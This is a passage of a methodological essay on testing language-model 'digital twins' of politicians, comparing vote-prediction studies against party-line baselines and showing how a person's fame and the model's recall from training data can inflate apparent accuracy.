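National party was the most useful attribute, as research on the parliament would predict, but its lead over European group was only 0.004. That lead came from members of the two groups on the right and members without a group. For members of the other five groups, European group was slightly more useful. Once the prompt included the national party, all the other attributes together added 0.006.

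These additions are all labels, not records. The closest thing to a record was a summary of each member's Wikipedia article. With it, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.779, slightly less than with the attributes. The small Qwen model improved from 0.670 to 0.697, but a Wikipedia article also describes a politician's party, which may explain the improvement.

The results therefore can't show that any of the models predicted members' votes better than the actual party line. They also can't separate the effect of labels from the effect of what the models remembered about named politicians, because every prompt included the name. Kreutner and colleagues have released their personas and code, and the votes are public, so another team could compare the models with the party line and rerun the prompts without names.

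Yang, Han and Baldwin, in *Demographics and Democracy*, report the missing comparison for a different set of European Parliament votes. Their models predicted a member's vote from what she had said in the debate on the proposal, without being given her name. The test set had equal numbers of votes for and against, and no abstentions.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the topic and the member's gender | 50.4% |
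| Her group's most common vote in the training data | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o with the topic and her speech | 84.2% |
| Her group's majority on that vote | 88.3% |

GPT-4o with the speech has a PRE of 54% against the group's usual vote, but −35% against the group's actual line. The model therefore made more errors than a rule based only on how the member's group had voted, even though a speech about the proposal under vote is about the most relevant record a tester could find.

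The group-line figure is somewhat too high because Yang and colleagues computed each majority from the test set and included the member's own vote. But choosing equal numbers of votes for and against probably made defections unusually common, which would lower the figure. Agreement within groups averaged 95.3% across the dataset. If agreement was similar on Kreutner and colleagues' 47 proposals, the actual group line would probably have scored well above Llama's 0.793.

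### The US House of Representatives

Li, Gong and Jiang (2024), in *Political Actor Agent*, simulated 432 members of the House in the Congresses that began in 2021 and 2023. Each member's profile included facts about the constituency, bills she had sponsored, 20 of her past votes, and personal information such as party, committees and education. The model assessed each bill in three roles: a trustee using her own judgement, a delegate of her voters, and a follower of her party leaders. It then combined the three views into a vote.

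In the simulation, the Speaker, the two party leaders, the chair of the relevant committee and members of related caucuses voted first. The other members' prompts then included these predicted votes.

With GPT-4o-mini and profiles built from only the earliest 20% of the data, the system predicted 91.8% of later votes correctly. Five older methods scored between 80.9% and 86.5% on the same split. Li and colleagues don't report how often the party line or the chamber majority would have been right, so their results aren't enough to compute a PRE. The system's PRE over the party line would be 18% if the party line were right on 90% of these votes, and −64% if it were right on 95%.

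Their ablations are more informative than Kreutner and colleagues' about names:

| Change to the system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.8% |
| Constituency removed | 90.9% |
| Names and bill numbers replaced with random numbers | 90.8% |
| Names swapped between members with different stances | 90.1% |
| Sponsored bills removed | 83.6% |
| Past votes removed | 83.4% |
| Personal information, including party, removed | 82.9% |
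| Leaders' votes not simulated first | 80.7% |
| Whole profile removed | 78.6% |

Removing or swapping the names lowered the score by less than two points, so recognising famous members by name explains little of it. Removing the past votes lowered it by 8.4 points even though the party stayed in the profile, which looks like evidence that the votes added information about the individual member.

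This comparison has the same weakness as others that use labels-only prompts. Without past votes, the model was right only 83.4% of the time, even though it had each member's party and her leaders' predicted votes. If predicting the party line would have been more accurate, some of the 8.4-point gain from adding past votes came from correcting the model's poor use of party information. Twenty past votes also show what kinds of bills a party's members support, and a colleague's votes might show this equally well. A tester could check this by giving each simulated member the votes of someone else in her party. Accuracy was lower when the profile contained every vote in the training data instead of a sample of 20.

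The system predicts the party leaders' votes before anyone else's, so each run already contains a forecast of the party line. Li and colleagues could have built a partisan baseline from it by giving every member the predicted vote of her party's leader. The system's improvement over that baseline would show what all the profiles added.

### Forecasting the party line

The party line in PRE is usually the majority position of a party's members, which is known only after they vote. A model that predicts votes in advance has to predict both the party's position and whether the member will follow it. If the developer claims only to forecast votes, a fair baseline must also forecast the line from information available before the vote, rather than use the actual line.

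The guessed group line in the European Parliament test is one such baseline. Other baselines could use the leaders' announced position, the party of the bill's sponsor, or the party's past votes on similar bills. A language model given only the party and the bill can also forecast the party line, if it predicts known votes well.

A party's announced position can differ from how most of its members vote. *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (2025) notes that researchers define defection as voting against either the party's majority or its agenda. When most members rebel against their leaders, a rebel is loyal by the first definition and a defector by the second, so the tester has to choose one definition before computing the scores.

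If the developer claims that a twin represents a particular member, the party's actual line is the right standard, just as a fitted baseline is for survey twins. The tester can remove the model's disadvantage by stating the party's position in the prompt and asking only whether the member will defect. Any remaining errors are then about the member, not the party.

Like any baseline, a party's actual line must be calculated without the vote it is used to predict. This matters most for small parties. If a national party has three members in the European Parliament, the line for each member is based on only two other votes. A party with a single member has no other votes to use, so the baseline must use the line of its European group.

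The choice of votes also matters, because a model of an individual politician can add almost nothing to the party line when parties are united. Kreutner and colleagues selected proposals that had their own press release and debate, which excluded the votes on the EU's migration and asylum package. Reporting PRE separately for united and divided parties would show whether a model does well where members differ.

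### Votes and private views

A model can predict a politician's votes well without representing her own views, because votes also reflect party discipline. In *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization*, Canen, Kendall and Trebbi used a voting model to separate lawmakers' own preferences from their leaders' control in the US Congress from 1927 to 2018. They estimate that party discipline accounted for about 65% of the polarization in roll-call votes in 2018, though the exact share is uncertain because their method depends on assumptions about how leaders exert pressure. Ordinary ideal-point models don't separate preferences from party control, so they would give the same position to a member who votes with her party out of conviction and one who does so out of fear of her leaders.

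Party discipline also depends on the size of the majority. Poole and Rosenthal point out that a party with a narrow majority needs nearly all its members' votes, while a party with a large one can let members vote against it to please their constituents. The same legislator may therefore defect more often after an election that enlarges her party's majority, even if her views haven't changed.

Legislators sometimes vote tactically. In 1884, Republicans nearly defeated a railroad bill in the House by proposing an amendment on racial discrimination. A vote for that amendment could reflect a belief about discrimination, a wish to defeat the bill, or both. Legislators also trade votes, supporting a colleague on one issue in return for help on another.

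Because of these pressures, a model can represent a politician's beliefs accurately and still predict her votes worse than the party line does. Suppose the legislator with 1,000 votes privately disagrees with her party on 150 of them but defects on only 50. A model that represented all her beliefs but not party discipline would predict 150 defections. It would be right about 50 and wrong about 100, so its accuracy would be 90% and its PRE over the party line would be −100%.

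Abstentions show the problem in real data. Kreutner and colleagues explain that when a European Parliament member's group and national party disagree, she has reasons to please both, because the group affects her influence in parliament and the national party chooses the candidates for the next election. She can abstain to avoid siding with either. Their best model almost never predicted an abstention, and they suspect this is partly because a simulated member faces no consequences for dissent.

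Votes are the right target for a model meant to predict whether a bill will pass, and the model should learn the effect of party discipline. But votes are a flawed measure of a politician's own opinions, because party discipline also influences them. Free votes, on which parties give no instructions, are better evidence of those opinions, but they are rare and cover only some subjects.

Candidate questionnaires may be better still. In several countries, candidates answer the same policy questions before an election so that voters can compare them. The answers often show degrees of support, and candidates give them without pressure from a party whip. The partisan baseline is also easy to calculate as the average answer of the other candidates in the same party.

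Party would still explain a lot, since Lauderdale and colleagues found that state legislators' policy opinions follow ideology much more closely than citizens' do. Candidates also write their answers for voters, sometimes with help from staff or guidance from the party, so a questionnaire measures the views a politician is willing to publish. Published answers may also be in a model's training data, so the model could recall them instead of inferring them.

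A good test would have the model use a politician's earlier speeches and votes to predict their answers to a new questionnaire, before those answers are published. Comparing the answers with the politicians' later votes would show how often they vote with their party against their stated views. A model meant to represent politicians should predict both the answer and the vote in those cases.

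## Why famous people make individual modelling look better than it is

Developers often demonstrate digital twins on famous people because the material is easy to find and an audience can recognise the result. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Character-LLM*, 2023) trained models to act as nine characters, including Beethoven, Julius Caesar and Socrates, using Wikipedia pages as profiles. The survey *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists well-known characters, Wikipedia and literary works among the usual sources of profiles. Some developers use an author's own writing, as Schwitzgebel and colleagues did for their model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

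A good result on such a person is weak evidence that the same method would work for a private user. Fame can raise a twin's score in several ways, and some of them raise the stereotype baseline as well:

| What fame changes | Stereotype baseline | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The model met the person's position in its training data | Unchanged | Rises if the position departs from the party's |
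| The test covers subjects that divide the parties | Rises | Usually falls |
| The test covers subjects the person has already discussed | Little change | Rises |
| The person gives the same answer every time | Rises | Rises in points, but not as a share of the possible gain |
| Judges know only the person's public image | Would probably rise too | Rises if the image includes well-known departures |

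### Recall instead of inference

Suppose a Republican senator is well known for supporting a carbon tax. A developer gives a model two hours of interviews with her, none of which discuss the climate, and asks whether she supports the tax. The model answers yes, while the partisan baseline predicts no. The model gets credit for predicting her departure from the party's usual position, although its answer probably came from news articles in its training data. It would have no such articles to draw on for an unknown state legislator who held the same opinion and gave the same interviews.

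Recall should help a model most in predicting when a famous person departs from the party line. Senators make the news far more often when they break with their party than when they vote with it. The partisan baseline can't use that coverage, so recall can raise the model's gain over the baseline as well as its raw agreement.

The evidence that language models better recall what appeared more often in their training data comes from factual questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and over 55% of those with 10,000. The researchers also retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents, and its accuracy fell sharply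 on questions that had many such documents in the original data, so the link is probably causal.

A subject's fame alone wasn't enough for a model to answer accurately. When fewer than five documents mentioned the subject and the answer together, the number that mentioned either one no longer predicted accuracy. If opinions work the same way, a model may fail to predict a film star's view of a carbon tax but correctly predict that of a minor legislator who campaigned for one. A tester should therefore consider how well known both the person and their position on each question are.

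*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views instead. A version of GPT-3 answered 35% of about 14,000 factual questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. Current models store far more facts, probably including facts about many politicians who were obscure to models in 2022. But the gap hasn't closed. A 2026 review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia), describes persistent failures on rarely mentioned knowledge. Nearly all this research concerns facts, and *CoLoTa* (2025) notes that earlier studies of obscure subjects tested memory rather than reasoning.

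A model can also link a name to a detailed public image. In *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) collected personality ratings of 226 public figures from 600 people. They then predicted the ratings from the numbers that GPT-3 uses to represent each figure's name. After correction for measurement error, the predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.78 to 0.88. The correlations were still 0.53 to 0.70 after controlling for likability, gender and year of birth.

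The name therefore supplied information that those labels didn't. Some of that information may still have been stereotypes about profession or party, which the controls left out. The public figures with the highest predicted openness were mostly artists, and those with the lowest were mostly autocrats and conservative politicians.

In a follow-up, *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024), ChatGPT-4 estimated how most people would rate each figure's personality. Its estimates correlated between 0.76 and 0.87 with the average human rating, compared with typically 0.56 to 0.66 for a single human rater. ChatGPT-4 was very good at reproducing reputations, but neither study collected self-reports from the public figures, so the results don't show whether those reputations were accurate.

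Both studies also tested whether predictions were better for more famous people. The correlation with Wikipedia page views was 0.16 in the first and 0.15 in the second, which is about 2% of the variance. These figures may understate the effect of fame because everyone in the sample was famous. The sample came from the 300 most viewed people in a large database, and Cao and Kosinski dropped 74 whom too few raters recognised.

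No known study directly measures how fame affects the prediction of opinions, so the size of the effect is unknown. The voting studies offer only indirect evidence. Hiding members' names lowered the accuracy of Li and colleagues' simulation of the House by about a point. But most members of a parliament are fairly obscure, so the effect could be small on average and still large for the few who are widely known.

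### Subjects that famous people talk about

To test a twin of a public figure, a tester needs the person's real answers, which usually means asking about subjects the person has discussed. This can leave out important subjects. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) collected posts on X by the leaders of Spain's Socialists, the conservative People's Party and the radical-right Vox. They kept the issues that the public considered most important, provided that each leader had written at least ten original posts on each. They dropped health, which ranked third with the public, because Santiago Abascal of Vox had only four posts on it.

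The leaders also posted unevenly on the remaining issues. The final set held 304 posts by the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, on the economy and employment, and 27 on corruption. For Abascal, the figures were 30 and 114. The study examined how simulated readers react to a speaker's name, and it showed every post under all three names, so the imbalance did not bias that comparison. It could bias a test of digital twins that used the same selection rule. Such a test would also omit Abascal's views on health, which a model would probably have to infer.

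If the chosen topics divide the parties, they raise the stereotype baseline more than the gain from modelling the individual. This would apply to a politician who has discussed 50 of 100 policy questions, all 50 of them partisan, and has said little about the rest.

| Questions | Partisan baseline | Twin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 she has discussed | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| 50 she has not discussed | 65% | 70% | 5 points |
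| All 100 | 77.5% | 81% | 3.5 points |

A developer who tests only the first 50 can report 92% agreement instead of 81%, even though the twin's gain is smaller on those questions.

The opposite can happen when she has discussed a subject on which she holds an unusual view. In the tests on private people, interviews helped most with questions that the transcript had already answered. Training data about a famous person can work like a second transcript that the tester can't see, so deleting near-duplicates of the test questions from the supplied record doesn't remove what the model learned from them in training.

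Fame also affects which politicians end up in a test. Party leaders are famous partly because they set the party line, so party alone predicts their positions almost perfectly and a twin can add little. Mavericks are famous for breaking with their party in ways the press has covered at length. A test that includes both groups may show a modest average gain that comes entirely from these publicised disagreements. A twin of a backbencher whose disagreements got less coverage would not show that gain.

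### Rehearsed answers

A minister who has answered the same question fifty times, often with a briefing note, will probably give the same answer again. Most private people have never had to settle on a wording. A minister's public positions are likely steadier than their private opinions, though this is hard to check directly because sitting ministers' private opinions are difficult to survey.

Steadier answers improve every predictor's score. Suppose a person gives her settled answer to a yes/no question with probability *s*, and a predictor identifies her settled answer on a share *m* of questions. Then:

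expected agreement = *m* × *s* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *s*)

The second term counts the lucky cases in which both the predictor and the person miss her settled view. If the baseline identifies a share *b* of her settled answers, then:

gain = (*m* − *b*) × (2*s* − 1)

Here is the same model, with *m* at 85% and *b* at 75%, applied to two invented people:

| | Private person (*s* = 85%) | Public figure (*s* = 98%) |
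|---|---|---|
| Baseline's agreement | 67.5% | 74.0% |
| Model's agreement | 74.5% | 83.6% |
| Gain | 7.0 points | 9.6 points |
| Ceiling | 85% | 98% |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 40% | 40% |

The model has the same amount of information about both people, yet its gain is over a third larger for the public figure. The skill score removes this difference only if the public figure's ceiling is based on their own consistency. With the private person's ceiling of 85%, the public figure's twin would appear to achieve 87% of the possible gain instead of 40%.

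A skill score can't show whether a famous person believes her rehearsed answers. That may not matter for a digital twin meant to speak for her in public, but it does if the developer presents the result as evidence that the method captures private convictions.

### Judges who know the public image

Some tests replace scoring with human judges, who decide whether an answer sounds like the person. Almost anyone can serve as a judge when the person is famous, but most judges know only the person's public image.

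*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) uses 520 answers by 112 panellists on Question Time, a BBC debate programme. GPT-4 Turbo impersonated each panellist and answered the same audience questions, using the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article, which summarises their career and party affiliation. A representative sample of 948 Britons judged the imitations to be more authentic than the real answers. The difference was large when judges saw one answer at a time but small when they saw both side by side.

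The imitations often differed in content from what the panellists had said. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of the 255 pairs that judges had rated as different in content. The imitation took a different stance from the panellist in 13 of the 50, and the team estimates from this that about 13% of all the imitations did. But both answers took a stance in only 29 of the 50 pairs, so they disagreed in 45% of the pairs where stances could be compared. Across the whole set, imitations closer in content to the real answers did not seem more authentic.

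In a control condition, judges saw real answers under the name of another panellist chosen at random and rated them less authentic, so they were paying some attention to who was supposed to be speaking. But a random panellist could come from another party, or be a doctor or an actor, so a rough sense of the person's politics and profession would have been enough to notice the mismatch. A stricter control would use a real answer from a colleague in the same party. If judges accepted the colleague's answer as readily as the imitation, their ratings would not be evidence of individual modelling.

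The same problem can arise with someone who isn't famous. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), Guo, Zhu and colleagues built several imitations of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. For 30 everyday prompts and 30 about personal opinions, judges ranked the imitations' replies and the volunteer's real reply by how plausible it was that the volunteer had written each one. Seven judges who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real reply first most often. Five strangers, who had read a short profile covering the volunteer's education, work and demographics, preferred one of the imitations.

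With one volunteer and twelve judges, this is only a case study. The reported p-values are very small (p = 0.00000005 for the strangers' preference), but they come from many rankings by the same few people, so they can't show that other strangers would agree. The result still illustrates the danger of relying on judges who know a person mainly by labels. A celebrity's audience knows more than labels, but much of what it knows is the celebrity's reputation.

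Acquaintances are better judges, though style may influence their judgments. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a person's messages helped most with everyday chat, where tone matters, while retrieving old messages helped more with opinions. A tester interested in opinions could rewrite all the answers in the same plain style before anyone judges them. Comparing the twin's answers with the person's own recorded answers removes the need for judges.

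### The name without the record

Five tests can reduce these problems, but none removes them completely. The examples below use an invented senator and an obscure colleague with the same party, state and voting habits. Every prompt includes their labels, which predict both senators equally well.

| Prompt | Famous senator | Obscure colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 84% | 84% |
| Labels and name | 91% | 84% |
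| Labels and record, with the name removed | 87% | 87% |
| Labels, name and record | 92% | 87% |

If the fitted partisan baseline also scores 84%, the developer can report an eight-point gain for the senator, but her name alone produces seven of those points. The record adds three points without her name and only one with it, because the model can already give most of the answers from her name.

In the name-only test, a tester gives the model only the person's labels and name and asks for the person's position on each question. Both prompts being compared have to include the party, because otherwise the name may help just by revealing it. Kreutner and colleagues' name-only prompts added little accuracy, but the model recognised some members of the European Parliament. For 150 of the 653 who belonged to a group, it mentioned the correct group at least once in its written reasoning.

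Invented names are a useful control. Before their experiment, Yeste and colleagues asked their model 20 times about each Spanish leader, two plausible invented names and a meaningless code. The model named each leader's party correctly every time, and its answers never indicated that it recognised the invented people.

Even an invented name can carry demographic information. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that language models could infer ethnicity from synthetic names that appear in no voter file. If adding a name improves predictions for an unknown person, the name has probably revealed their ethnicity or sex, which the baseline should then include.

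A model that scores poorly on the name-only test may still recall the person's views when given the full prompt. It might fail to produce a senator's view on fishing quotas from her name alone, but recall it when the record quotes a phrase from one of her speeches.

### The record without the name

Deleting the name from the record doesn't reliably stop a model from using what it already knows about the speaker, because the content often identifies them. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the names of fictional characters with a placeholder and scored how well three models stayed in character, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's average fell from 2.88 to 2.79. The changes for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B were smaller and not statistically significant. These small changes don't prove that recall was unimportant, because the names of other characters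 stayed in the text, and a model could easily identify Harry Potter from the names of his friends Ron and Hermione.

Real politicians are just as hard to disguise. Yeste and colleagues removed three leaders' names, parties, campaign hashtags and user handles from 1,075 posts. They kept the names of other politicians because deleting those would have left many posts nearly empty. A simple keyword search missed most of the remaining clues to the writer's identity, but it still flagged 46% of the posts as implausible for at least one leader, for example because the writer spoke for the government.

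The tester therefore has to check whether the model can still identify the person. One way is to show the model each edited record and ask it to pick the author from 20 members of the same party, since with a mixed list it could score well just by recognising the party. Random guesses would be right 5% of the time. The tester can then report the gain separately for records whose author the model failed to identify.

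Another check is to put a party colleague's name on the senator's record. If the predictions move towards the colleague's known positions, the model is relying on the name. Names can affect how a model treats identical text. In the Spanish study, adding Sánchez's or Alberto Núñez Feijóo's name to a post lowered support among simulated readers by 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, and adding Abascal's lowered it by 0.19.

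Removing identifying details can also remove legitimate information. A senator's state and committee work help predict her views, so a lower score after editing isn't entirely due to the model no longer recalling what it memorised about her. Making the same cuts to obscure colleagues' records gives an estimate of how much the lost information lowers the score. This effect may be small for ordinary people. In *PersonaArena* (2026), ten annotators compared original and anonymised profiles of 20 social media users and chose the anonymised one as the better match to its author 53% of the time.

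What the check can't exclude is partial recognition. A model may fail to name the senator and still associate her phrases with her positions.

### Statements made after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorised a statement that didn't exist when its training data ended. Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama partly because its stated cutoff came before January 2024, when the first vote in their test took place. They warn that they couldn't verify the cutoff, and that the training data may include earlier votes on similar proposals. The tester also has to switch off web search, because it would let the model find statements made after the cutoff.

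The main weakness of the test is that politicians repeat themselves. If the senator opposed three gun bills before the cutoff, a model that has memorized those votes needs very little inference to predict her vote on a fourth. Subjects that first arose after the cutoff make better test questions, and changes of mind make better ones still. If she has dropped her support for the carbon tax and her recent interviews hint at the change, a model relying on memory will predict her old position, while one that uses the interviews has a chance of predicting the new one.

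A model also scores lower on later questions because its information is out of date, regardless of how well it uses a record. Yeste and colleagues compared how simulated left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers ranked the three leaders with how survey respondents of the same leanings did. The rankings matched in every monthly survey up to the model's cutoff in June 2024, but the match weakened among right-wing respondents from 2025. A twin's answers may likewise be based on an outdated version of its party's position. Stating the current position in the prompt fixes this.

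Later questions may be harder, so the tester can compare scores before and after the training cutoff for both the senator and her obscure colleagues. If the senator's gain falls from eight points to four while theirs stays at three, the drop is probably because the model can no longer rely on recall.

### Obscure members of the same party

To measure how much of the gain is associated with fame, the tester matches each famous politician with several little-known members of the same party who have similar regions, seniority and rates of defection. The tester gives the model records of the same length and type for each politician. In the invented example, the senator's gain is eight points and her colleague's is three, so five points of her gain are associated with fame.

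Recall may not explain all of the model's higher accuracy on a famous senator than on an obscure colleague. The senator may have become famous because her views were unusually clear, and her speeches may be more informative than her colleague's. Party leaders are easy to predict because they decide the party's position, and no choice of obscure members can match them on that.

A model trained on parliamentary records may have learned about politicians whom voters have never heard of. The name-only test should therefore cover the matched members too. If their names improve the predictions, those members aren't obscure enough for the comparison.

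### Results by level of fame

An average across all politicians can hide the fact that the gain over a stereotype baseline exists only for famous ones. Reporting the gain separately for several levels of fame shows this, provided that the measure of fame reflects how much the model's training data contains about each politician.

Wikipedia page views are the usual measure, and on average they work fairly well. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with how readily 22 models produced each name, and found an average correlation of 0.70. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) measured exposure directly by counting how often each name appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the OLMo models' public training data. For people, page views and appearances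 had a rank correlation of 0.82.

That figure overstates how well page views rank individuals, because the sample included only the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned of 5,000 people. A measure that told those two groups apart but ordered people at random within each would reach 0.75. Within the groups, the correlation was 0.56 for the most mentioned people and 0.003 for the least mentioned. Page views can therefore separate famous politicians from obscure ones but can't rank the obscure ones.

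Two or three broad bands are safer than a fine scale. With an OLMo model, a tester could also count the training documents that mention both the politician and the issue, which is closer to what Kandpal and colleagues found to matter.

The top band will often hold only a few leaders and mavericks, so its interval will be wide. The bottom band is more relevant to private users, especially the people in it whose names add nothing to the prediction. But these people are still politicians, with more settled and more partisan opinions than most of the public, so a gain among them still needs to be confirmed on private individuals.
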